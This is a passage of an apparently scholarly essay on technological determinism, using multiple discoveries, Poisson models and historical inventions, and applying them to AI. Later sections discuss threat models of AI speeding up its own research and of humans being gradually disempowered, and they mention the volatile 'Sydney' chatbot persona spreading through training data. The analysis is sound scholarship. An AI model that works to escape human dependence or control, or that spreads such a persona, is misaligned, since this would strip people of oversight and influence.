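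Robert Merton, a founder of the sociology of science, called such cases "multiples" and studied 264 of them. In 1961 he reversed the usual question by asking why only one person makes some discoveries. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his view that these "singletons" are the "residual cases, requiring special explanation". He thought most singletons were multiples cut short. Part of his evidence, as the historian John Hedley Brooke explains, was how much scientists worry about priority. They behave as if someone else is about to publish, and when someone does, they usually drop the problem, leaving one recorded discoverer where there might have been two.

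This is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to test, because a defender can describe any singleton as a multiple that publication prevented. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton himself calling it an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis".

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) is more cautious than he was two years earlier. He points out that historians know who solved a problem but seldom how many people tried and failed. A discovery is inevitable only if enough competent people work on it. If a funding body tries to avoid duplication by paying just one team, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. Merton also thinks genius matters, because it takes a large group of people, working for longer, to replace one genius. Other scientists also made at least 32 of Lord Kelvin's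 discoveries, but it took some thirty scientists to do so.

### Aluminium and the telephone

The argument from multiples requires that the inventors worked independently and invented the same thing. One of the best cases is the method smelters still use to make aluminium, which *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) cites as evidence that technologies arrive in a fixed order. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France each dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a fluoride mineral, and passed an electric current through the solution to release the metal. Neither knew about the other. Hall first obtained aluminium on 23 February, and Héroult applied for a French patent on 23 April.

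The two methods matched so closely because chemistry left few good alternatives. Passing a current through a solution in water releases hydrogen instead of aluminium. Pure aluminium oxide melts only at about 2,050°C, but it dissolves in cryolite at around 1,000°C. Chemists could already make the metal with sodium, but this was very expensive.

Hall and Héroult worked independently, but both relied on a book about aluminium by Henri Sainte-Claire Deville, the French chemist who had developed the sodium process. Hall's chemistry teacher had told his students that whoever found a cheap way to make the metal would grow rich. Both men also depended on improved dynamos, which had recently made large electric currents affordable, so a process that consumed a lot of electricity was now worth inventing.

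The telephone is a more famous but weaker case. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office by a few hours, as (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts. Bell filed a patent application, while Gray filed only a caveat, which entitled him to a warning if anyone else tried to patent the same technology. According to Lemley, Bell did not get his telephone to work until March, and Gray's receiver was better than Bell's.

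Their transmitters differed too. In Gray's, the speaker's voice moved a rod in a liquid, which varied the resistance of the circuit. Bell's application mainly described a magnetic device and mentioned variable resistance only briefly. Yet when Bell first transmitted intelligible speech, on 10 March, he used a liquid transmitter much like Gray's. The patent examiner later swore that he had shown Bell Gray's caveat, but he had earlier sworn the opposite, and Bell denied it, so it remains uncertain how independent Bell was on this point.

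Bell and Gray also had different aims. Gray, an expert in telegraph equipment, cared most about sending several telegraph messages along one wire, which the telegraph companies badly wanted. He thought transmitting speech had much less commercial value. Without Bell, someone would probably still have transmitted speech within a few years, since Edison was working on the problem as well. It is less clear that anyone would have hurried to sell telephones to households.

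IPBiz's blog post *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) makes a general version of this objection, faulting Lemley for assuming that simultaneous inventors all had the same invention. Lemley treats Edison's lamp as an improvement on one that William Sawyer and Albon Man had already patented, with bamboo in place of carbonised paper. Many people made an incandescent lamp, but far fewer made one that lasted long enough to sell. Defining an invention broadly therefore produces more multiples, but these support only the claim that some device, whatever its form, would have performed the function.

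### How many inventions nobody makes

Even a long list of genuine multiples would not show that most possible inventions get made. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price explained why by imagining 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Some of them will grab the same apple, and many apples will be left untouched.

Suppose that people make each possible invention *m* times, on average, in a given period. If chance alone decides which ones they make, the share made exactly *k* times is

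*e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

This is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent and fairly rare events occur. It gives these results:

| Average (*m*) | Never made | Made once | Made more than once | Multiples as a share of inventions made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

If each possible invention is made independently three times on average, the pattern matches Merton's description. People make 95 per cent of possible inventions, and singletons are the exception. If the average is one, historians would still find many multiples, even though more than a third of possible inventions would never appear.

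The model allows an estimate of how many possible inventions were never made, which nobody can count directly. It implies that the number of triple discoveries divided by the number of doubles equals *m*/3. Merton's list had 179 doubles and 51 triples, so the average, *m*, is about 0.85. At that average, people miss 43 per cent of possible discoveries in the period.

Simonton, a psychologist who studies genius, reports a fuller test from 1978 in *Abstracts 1-199*, a summary of his own papers. The Poisson distribution accounted for almost all the variation in the lists compiled by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded that technical advance is "to a large measure indeterminate", and that luck matters too much for either social determinism or the great-genius theory to hold. In a second study, of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, he again found most support for chance,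 followed by the spirit of the times.

The model assumes, for simplicity, that every invention is equally likely, that inventors do not influence one another, and that nobody hears of a rival's success before finishing. In reality, news of a first discovery usually prevents a second, so the model's "period" is best understood as the time before the news gets out. If news stopped many people who were close to success, the true average is higher than the lists suggest, and fewer discoveries were at risk of being missed.

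The assumption of equal likelihood is clearly wrong. With *m* at 0.85, Merton's list should contain about 11 discoveries with four discoverers, two with five, and probably none with six or more. It actually contains 17, 6 and 11, respectively. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found the same surplus of large multiples in four datasets, including Merton's. Discoveries evidently differ widely in how many people they attract.

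Unequal chances make a list of multiples even less informative about what people missed. If a tenth of possible discoveries are attractive, people might make each of those three times on average, but each of the others only 0.05 times. In that case, 58 per cent of the discoveries they make would be multiples, yet 86 per cent of possible discoveries would remain unmade. A determinist could fairly reply that people would still make 95 per cent of the attractive ones.

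Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable. They searched citation records for influential papers that had each displaced the same earlier paper, so that later authors cited the new work instead of the old, and counted these papers as multiples. One of their examples is the structure of DNA, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James Watson and Francis Crick in 1953. But Watson and Crick had drawn on Franklin's data. A database of published papers also omits discoveries that nobody made, so it cannot show that breakthroughs are inevitable.

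The index that Li and colleagues used to detect displacement has another problem. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) show in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that a single citation from one simultaneous paper to the other can move the citing paper's score from the top of the scale to the bottom. The method can therefore overlook real multiples as well as count doubtful ones.

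### Rates of independent discovery

A better approach is to start with all the research in a field and measure how much of it someone else duplicated. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts:

| Evidence | Rate of independent duplication |
|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 academics in 1966 | About 2.5% of projects |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | At most 5.6% |
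| Disputes over who invented first at the US patent office, 1998–2014 | About 0.02% of successful applications |

In the 1966 survey, 63 per cent of the academics said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once. This is compatible with the low rate per project, because a scientist who completes forty projects, each with a 2.5 per cent risk, has a 64 per cent chance of being beaten at least once.

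The protein figures are especially good evidence, because researchers deposit almost every structure in a shared database before they publish it. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could therefore see when two teams had been working on closely related proteins without relying on anyone's memory. Michaël Bikard instead looked for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same brackets. He found 10,927 apparent twins in a medical database of 29.3 million papers. His method can only detect papers with enough citations, so it does not give a reliable overall rate. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, he also notes that some twins are more alike than others.

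Patent lawsuits seem to give the opposite result. Lemley cites evidence that between 90 and 98 per cent of modern suits are against independent inventors, not copiers. But companies sue over patents that turned out to be valuable, and a defendant who did not copy may have reached the idea years later, when it was easier. The official disputes instead undercount simultaneous invention, since they arose only when both parties sought a patent on the same invention at about the same time.

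Clancy uses the rates for academic research to estimate how long it would take someone else to publish an idea if its discoverer dropped it. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody does so is between 54 and 67 per cent over twenty years, but only 5 to 13 per cent over a century. An individual could therefore bring forward an ordinary discovery by decades, even if it was nearly certain to be made eventually.

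The calculation treats all ideas alike, but Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be important and much rarer for the rest. Any chemist could recognise the value of cheap aluminium, for example. Many people pursue such inventions, which make up most of the lists of famous multiples.

### What independent inventors share

Hall and Héroult arrived at the same process although they lived in different countries, had different teachers and spoke different languages, so those differences evidently did not matter much. But their case cannot show whether a market for metals, a patent system or a supply of trained chemists mattered, because both men had all of these. Multiples show that individuals are replaceable, but they cannot show that a society's institutions and demands are, because these are usually the same for all the inventors in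 a multiple.

Merton similarly thought multiples proved that scientists far apart are responding to much the same social and intellectual forces. Lemley, too, attributes simultaneous invention partly to consumer demand and wide access to knowledge. A constructivist could therefore accept every case that Ogburn and Thomas collected and still believe that a society with different demands would have produced different machines.

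To test that belief, historians need communities that were cut off from one another, and war has sometimes separated scientists who started with the same knowledge. Clancy describes a study by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger of the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. The share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent. The titles of the two sides' papers also became less alike with each year of the war, so scientists were moving to different subjects instead of duplicating one another's work.

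Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation from each other for much longer. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that the two groups had specialised in different fields by the end of the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent twenty years on a problem that nobody he asked in America could solve, until a Soviet colleague told him that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems.

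These cases are strong evidence that research can take different directions for decades, but they do not rule out convergence over a longer time. They also concern particular results, and the two sides could have had equally good mathematics while knowing different theorems.

### Agriculture, writing and wheels in the Americas

The peoples of the Americas and of Eurasia developed separately for more than ten thousand years. Yet Barnett and colleagues list many things the Aztecs shared with the Spaniards who arrived in 1519, including irrigation, street grids, currency, monumental stone buildings and the concept of zero.

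Agriculture and writing are the most convincing examples. People in Mexico bred maize from a wild grass about 9,000 years ago, and people in the Andes domesticated the potato. Mesoamericans were writing by the middle of the first millennium BCE, in scripts that developed independently of those in the Old World. This is better evidence than the Hall and Héroult case, because the societies as well as the individuals were different. It suggests that dense populations are likely to farm where they can, and that their rulers and priests will then look for ways to keep records.

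But the timing and form of these inventions varied widely. Mesopotamians were writing more than two thousand years before anyone in Mexico. Large states seem to need records, but not necessarily written ones. The Incas ruled an empire of perhaps ten million people without any writing that scholars have recognised, and kept their accounts on knotted cords called khipus.

Barnett and colleagues also count the wheel among the technologies that distant civilisations developed independently, but the evidence from the Americas is against them. Potters on Mexico's Gulf coast made small clay animals that rolled on axles and wheels. Archaeologists have found no full-sized cart from before the Spanish conquest. Some Mesoamericans understood how a wheel works, yet their societies moved goods by porter and canoe.

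The usual explanation is that Mexico had no horses or oxen to pull a cart, and much of the country is mountainous. This is reasonable but incomplete, because a wheelbarrow needs no animal. The Chinese used wheelbarrows about two thousand years ago, but Europeans seem not to have used them widely until the Middle Ages, millennia after they first had carts. If the lack of draught animals does explain Mexico's case, the order in which technologies appear depends partly on local conditions that technology did not create.

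The Old World does not provide many independent inventions of the wheel either. Wheeled vehicles appeared from Mesopotamia to central Europe within a few centuries of 3500 BCE, and the idea may have spread from a single place. Barnett and colleagues also leave out much that the Aztecs lacked, such as iron tools, glass and guns.

### Replayed history and late inventions

The writer Kevin Kelly makes the strongest version of the convergence argument in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He expects that if history started over, the same main technologies would appear in roughly the same order, though their details could vary. Electric light would be invented again, for example, but the bulb might have a different shape and a different inventor.

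Kelly compares technology with biological evolution, as Barnett and colleagues do. Vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved camera-like eyes, in which a lens focuses light on a retina. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres run in front of the retina and leave a blind spot where they pass through it. The octopus eye has none because its fibres run behind the retina. Optics explains why the two eyes are so alike, but not why only one has this defect.

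Nobody can replay history, so the argument depends on indirect evidence. One test is whether inventions appear soon after they become possible. Many did not, although Barnett and colleagues believe that inventions routinely do. Weavers had passed the shuttle through the threads by hand for thousands of years before John Kay patented the flying shuttle in 1733. His device let a weaver drive the shuttle across the loom by jerking a cord. The wood, string and ingenuity it required had been available since antiquity.

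The maser, the forerunner of the laser, also came late. It amplifies microwaves through a process Einstein described in 1917. In an essay quoted by (Roughly) Daily, Brian Potter cites the historian Joan Bromberg's finding that the necessary science and technology had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Townes and his students had a maser working in 1954.

Yet the maser was also a case of multiple invention. Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov developed the same idea in Moscow, and Joseph Weber described the principle publicly in 1952. After more than thirty years in which nobody built a maser, several people thought of one at nearly the same time. Work on radar during the Second World War had given many physicists experience with microwaves and better equipment for producing them. That helps explain why any of several physicists could have invented the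 maser first, and why nobody did so as early as 1930.

The claim that inventions appear once they are possible cannot be disproved if historians keep adding technical requirements until the delay disappears. Determinists can explain almost any delay this way, for instance by saying that the maser had to wait for good microwave equipment or that wheeled suitcases are of little use without smooth floors. Even if the maser did require good microwave equipment, the radar equipment that made it practical existed largely because governments at war had paid for it.

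## Whether the rejection hindered reasoning about AI

Allan Dafoe began his doctorate in science and technology studies at Cornell University, where Trevor Pinch, Ronald Kline and Michael Lynch taught. He wanted to explain large patterns, such as Moore's law and the long rise in the energy that civilisations use. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalls being told there that this was technological determinism, a straw man that nobody took seriously. He went on to study great-power relations and later became the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

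Dafoe accepts that constructivists were asking different questions from his. Interviews and archives are good sources on who made a decision and why. But wars are rare, so a historian who follows one firm for ten years will probably never see military competition at work. He thinks the constructivists' mistake was to also dismiss claims about large patterns. He calls the resulting neglect "a real loss for the history of technology".

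Kline and Lynch had themselves remarked that determinism had become an insult in technology studies, which makes Dafoe's recollection credible. But his complaint is about history, and showing that the neglect also harmed later thinking about AI requires showing that people who reason about AI needed something the missing research would probably have given them. Two self-reinforcing processes that AI writers now study offer a way to check this.

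### AI that speeds up AI research

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. AI companies now have a modest version of this process. Their researchers delegate coding and experiments to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. This helps the researchers get more done and build a better model, which can take on more of the work.

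OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has tried to measure this. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23 per cent. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, points out that the results were very uneven. Agents failed at 75 per cent of the tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

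Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a study of the AI company Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research.

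Linch (2026) explains in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that agents do not directly supply more chips or data, so they must make research work far more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Suppose that a project's steps happen one after another, and that agents can speed up steps that used to take three-quarters of the time. To halve the total time, they must do those steps three times as fast. They must do them six times as fast if those steps used to take 60 per cent of the time, and no speed is enough if they took 50 per cent.

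Problems also get harder as researchers solve the easy ones. Suppose that the first improvement takes 12 months, and that every improvement makes research 1.5 times as fast:

| How much harder each problem is than the last | Months for the first four improvements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 | Progress accelerates |
| 1.5 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Progress stays steady |
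| 2 times | 12, 16, 21.3, 28.4 | Progress slows |

In all three cases, AI improves the research that improves AI, but progress accelerates only when research speeds up by more than the problems get harder. METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration, which suggests that Anthropic's research was speeding up by more than its problems were getting harder. The evidence from OpenAI is harder to interpret. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but that available computing power had also grown substantially. More than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

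A researcher who applied SCOT to this case would begin by asking what counts as progress. OpenAI reports on experiments, lines of code and tasks, while METR used an index of AI capabilities. A company, its investors and its safety staff may each prefer a different measure. The question is useful because, as eWeek observes, 3.1 times as much running time for agents need not produce 3.1 times as much science. But SCOT offers no way to find out how fast the problems are getting harder, because that depends on software and chips, and strong constructivists avoid explaining anything by what a technology can do.

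Actor-network theorists can cite such causes. In Callon's study of the electric car, a plan with wide support collapsed when a catalyst failed, and a shortage of chips or electricity could do the same to AI companies' plans. However, Callon could identify the weak point only afterwards, and his account contains no rates of change. Arthur's model of path dependence is more exact, but it explains which of several technologies wins as people adopt them, not how quickly a technology improves when it does some of its own research. The model can help explain how AI agents might entrench existing designs, because if agents work best on the kinds of model that people already build, researchers will have less reason to try other kinds.

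The closest earlier theory comes from the study of long-run growth. In the equation that Turchin and colleagues tested, d*T*/d*t* = *kNT*, technology grows with the number of people, *N*, who might invent something. If AI systems do the inventing, and their effective number rises in proportion to *T*, the equation becomes

d*T*/d*t* = *cT*²

where *c* is a constant. The solution reaches infinity at a finite date. Nothing real can do that, so the equation implies that some limit it leaves out, such as energy or time for experiments, will eventually slow the process.

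### Competition that displaces people

The other process does not require AI to improve itself. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. AI could weaken that dependence even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

A firm that replaces staff with cheaper AI can undersell its rivals, which then have to do the same. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of it. As workers lose wages, they have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what workers want. Expectations speed this up, because if people expect AI to take over accountancy, fewer will train as accountants, and employers will need the AI more.

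Kulveit and colleagues think that culture has depended on people in a similar way. A belief that badly harmed its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep such a belief going without human followers. One of their examples is "Sydney", a volatile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies could imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduced it easily.

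States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can withhold their cooperation. Governments funded by oil depend less on taxpayers and are often less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments funded by AI profits to behave similarly. Norway is a partial exception, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Its history suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them, though it does not show for how long.

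These changes can also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to lobby for weaker rules, which increases their profits. Governments could tax those profits and support people who have lost their jobs, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

Much of this would be difficult to study with SCOT. Researchers who use it look for groups that take part in a dispute, but here people lose the means to take part. Winner had raised this problem in his discussion of the tomato harvester, which removed small growers from later arguments about its design. Actor-network theory fits the case better because it treats a ruler's power as a set of ties to soldiers, clerks and machines, which draws attention to what happens when machines replace the soldiers. Lock-in describes the likely end point, in which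 no single firm or state gains by going back to human staff. None of these ideas shows how far the process will go. A long fall in labour's share of income would be some evidence that it had started.

*Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in January 2025. In August 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?* drew on STS and sociology to argue that the feedback described in the earlier paper all runs in one direction. People who lose work or status may organise against AI, as English textile workers did against machinery in 1811 and 1812. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. The expectation of powerful AI could therefore cause social upheaval before the technology arrives, and the upheaval could change or stop its development.

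This is a valuable correction, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider opposing forces, including regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms. They expect these to be stopgaps because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more reason people have to get round it. They also point out that strikes lose their force as employers need fewer workers. The Hollywood writers won their strike while studios still needed scripts from them. If both arguments are right, resistance is likely to be most effective early, when the harm that would motivate it is still small.

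### Whom the writers on AI risk cite

If the quarrel over determinism cut AI researchers off from STS, we would expect them to cite little of it. *Gradual Disempowerment* begins its discussion of earlier work in history and the social sciences with Dafoe's 2015 article on determinism. Otherwise it draws mainly on economists, political scientists and scholars of cultural evolution, a field that explains the spread of ideas by analogy with natural selection. That discussion includes nothing by Pinch, Bijker, Hughes, Callon or Latour, though the paper does cite a chapter on algorithms by Tarleton Gillespie, from a collection that brought together media and STS scholars.

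Kulveit and colleagues make some arguments that closely resemble older ones, though they reached them in a different way. Hughes had described how investment and skills keep a system growing, and Callon how mutual dependence makes a network hard to reverse. Van Lente and Rip had shown how a promise can become a requirement, much as expected automation discourages people from learning a trade.

One paper cannot represent a whole literature, and overlap with earlier work does not prove that anything was lost. Economists have their own theories of competition and increasing returns, and an author who can use those may not need Hughes. A shortage of case studies is the more likely gap. Hughes and Callon both studied systems that seemed unstoppable to the people inside them and then slowed, split or failed, and *Gradual Disempowerment* has few such examples.

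### Mechanize and the fixed course of AI

An essay of October 2025 shows what determinism looks like when its defenders ignore the constructivists altogether. Barnett and colleagues, who founded a company called Mechanize to automate all work, hold that humanity will develop much the same technologies in much the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". Their argument can be set out in four steps:

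1. People discover technologies in an order that they do not choose.
2. Societies cannot forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages.
3. AI that replaces workers will be more competitive than AI that assists them.
4. Full automation is therefore inevitable, and people should welcome it and hasten it.

Simultaneous inventions are weak evidence that technologies arrive in a fixed order, because lists of them leave out whatever nobody invented. The essay also cites GPT-4. It estimates from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that the computing power needed to train the model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Dafoe made a similar but more cautious argument to 80,000 Hours. He said that the main ideas behind neural networks came long before computers were cheap enough to exploit them, and that once computing is cheap, any doctoral student can try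 things out, so someone will probably find what works. This is a good reason to expect a breakthrough within a certain period, but it doesn't explain why computing power became cheap when it did or what people then did with it.

Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, objects that several decisions made AI arrive sooner. Google published the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, when secrecy would have been more profitable. Donors who expected no return paid for OpenAI's early work. He believes such choices brought general AI decades closer, but this is hard to establish because other laboratories were working on similar problems. His older examples of delay include a geared device for tracking the heavens that Greeks built in the second century BC. Nobody built anything as complex again for well over a thousand years.

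As Drago notices, the essay's claim about overwhelming advantages is narrower than its opening. Barnett and colleagues concede that governments restricted nuclear power, but explain that coal and gas were adequate substitutes. They put more weight on nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could have built them, and South Africa dismantled its own. Treaties, alliances and threats affected who has the bomb, even though they did not abolish it. The essay also lists failed attempts to control printing, the export of British machinery and strong encryption, but a fair test would have to include successful attempts too.

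Human cloning looks like a technology that people have forgone despite its competitive advantage. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades to bring any such advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. They may be right, but Drago complains that their position can no longer be refuted, because they can say of any forgone technology that it didn't matter enough. They could answer this by naming, in advance, technologies with overwhelming advantages and saying how soon each should spread.

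Drago's main example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years before either could compete with coal. He says that renewables now provide close to half of the world's electricity. They produce roughly one-third, and his figure is closer to their share of generating capacity. Still, subsidies changed which source of power became cheap, and when. This is evidence that people can steer between substitutes, but Barnett and colleagues already accept that. It would count against them only if AI that assists workers were a close substitute for AI that replaces workers.

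They deny that it is, using the example of cleaning a room. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Robots would therefore remove a limit on output, but buyers also care about cost, reliability and who pays for damage. Laws affect all of these. American steamboat owners kept competing after Congress required safer boilers, and an authority that governed every competitor could similarly tax automation or require human supervision.

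The essay's argument is stronger for rival states, because no such authority governs them. A country that gave up large gains from AI might fall behind one that did not. But unusually few parties would have to agree. A handful of companies train the most powerful models, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The essay does not show that agreement is impossible, though it might be very difficult.

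The last step undermines the rest. Barnett and colleagues want to hasten automation because it could bring medical cures to people now alive. If so, it matters a great deal whether automation comes in ten years or in fifty, and they admit that people can delay it. Delay would be just as valuable to anyone who thinks AI is dangerous and wants to make it safer first. The arrival of full automation also doesn't settle who will own the machines. Some choices could also end the process. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. A nuclear war would almost certainly have changed the course of technology.

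Constructivists had exposed several of these mistakes decades earlier. Pinch and Bijker complained that histories of technology covered almost nothing but successes. Their study of the bicycle showed that people can agree on a technology's function without agreeing on its form, yet the essay's evidence that technologies will develop "in roughly the same way" mostly concerns function. The essay also fits what Wyatt called justificatory determinism, because in it a company calls its own product inevitable and ends by advertising for engineers.

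Drago goes too far, however, when he says that people who believed their cause was inevitable would not need to work for it. That confuses determinism with fatalism, since a person can think something is bound to happen and still try to hasten it. The essay also contains the argument that whoever holds back will lose to competitors, which studies of single machines cannot answer. A reply requires evidence about how strong the competition is, and constructivists collected very little.

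### Belief in transformative AI

Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI can help to create the race it predicts, because competition depends partly on what people expect to win. They also trace how the belief gained authority. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Vinge's confident predictions and relied on surveys of experts. But most respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised, where people who took the idea seriously were probably over-represented.

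Sceptics have also relied too heavily on their curves. Theodore Modis, who thinks that technologies grow along an S-shaped curve and then level off, fitted one to internet use in the early 2000s and expected use to stabilise at around 72 per cent of the population. Internet use in the United States is now about 92 per cent. Fisher and Severini conclude that both camps rely on assumptions about history that computer scientists are no better placed to judge than anyone else.

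Their argument explains why companies started the race better than it explains what the race has produced. Investors paid for OpenAI's agents because of what they believed about the future, but that belief does not explain why the agents can complete 46 per cent of their tasks. People have a reason to use a tool that works, whatever they think about the distant future.

One person also cannot easily leave the race by changing his mind. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September 2026 for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. The same weekend, his company published an account of how AI was speeding up its research. A constructivist could cite the episode as proof that people inside the industry see alternatives, but a determinist could answer that one company's alternatives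 are worth little while its rivals continue.

Other critics question whether "AI" refers to a single thing with a future of its own. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that it is a marketing term for a collection of different technologies. Their argument helpfully reminds readers that companies choose what to build and whom to sell it to. But a technology shaped by social choices can still reinforce its own development. Companies chose to use agents for AI research, and the agents' work helps them build better agents.

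The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject determinism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Hospitals and banks have to change their rules and retrain staff before they can use a new tool. The argument applies less well to AI laboratories, where the people who build the tools also use them and can adopt a new one within days.

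The Hungarian philosopher Mihály Héder kept part of determinism without giving up the social explanation. In *AI and the Resurrection of Technological Determinism* (2021), he argued that lock-in lets a small group of people force later generations onto a technological path, so that technology seems to those generations to determine their choices. Digital technologies can become entrenched quickly because copying software costs almost nothing, and with AI the software may also act on its own. He thought the scale of the effort to regulate AI might reflect how much lock-in people expect from it.

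### Theory, data and conversation

The rejection of determinism could have harmed thinking about AI by leaving it without theories, data, or people to argue with. The evidence that it lacked theories is weak. Good described self-improving machines in 1965, before anyone in STS was a constructivist. Arthur and David worked out increasing returns in the 1980s, when the turn against determinism was at its height, despite sociologists' disapproval. Some of the best accounts of self-reinforcing change came from technology studies, including MacKenzie's work on expectations and Hughes's on momentum. These accounts lack equations, but an AI researcher could have added them.

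There is better evidence of a lack of data. Estimating how long AI can keep speeding up AI research would be easier with many earlier cases in which a technology helped to improve itself, including cases that stalled. Machine tools make better machine tools, for example, and computers help to design computers. Constructivists studied single disputes in ways that make such comparisons difficult. Even the causes of Moore's law went largely unexamined until Mollick's 2006 history. Researchers from other fields did much of the long-run measurement. For example, a 2013 study by Béla Nagy and colleagues measured how the costs of 62 technologies fell over time.

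Constructivists did not necessarily cause the gap. People trained in interviews and archives might never have compiled large datasets, whatever they thought about determinism. Economic historians could also have done the work, and nobody in STS could have stopped them. At most, the evidence suggests that hostility to large questions discouraged some of the people who knew the history of machines best, as it seems to have discouraged Dafoe.

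The best-supported of the three harms is a lack of conversation. Fisher and Severini, who are critical of claims about transformative AI, blame universities for some of the faults they find. They say that the disciplines best placed to discuss long-run technological change often dismissed the subject, especially when it came from people in the technology industry, and so the debate went on without the rigour of academic review. STS was far from alone in this. In 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel observed that most AI researchers were deeply sceptical of such ideas, and many economists still prefer to look no more than ten years ahead. AI writers were also partly responsible, since they could have read Hughes and MacKenzie on their own.

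The silence between constructivists and determinists hurt both. Constructivists missed the chance to apply their work on expectations to the AI industry, which was about to spend hundreds of billions of dollars based on an expectation. Determinists missed corrections to their history. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that Tokugawa Japan had lost the technology of firearms, a claim historians now reject. He also dated Britain's decision to build a national grid to the Second World War, but Parliament passed the law in 1926. Neither correction refutes his theory of competition.
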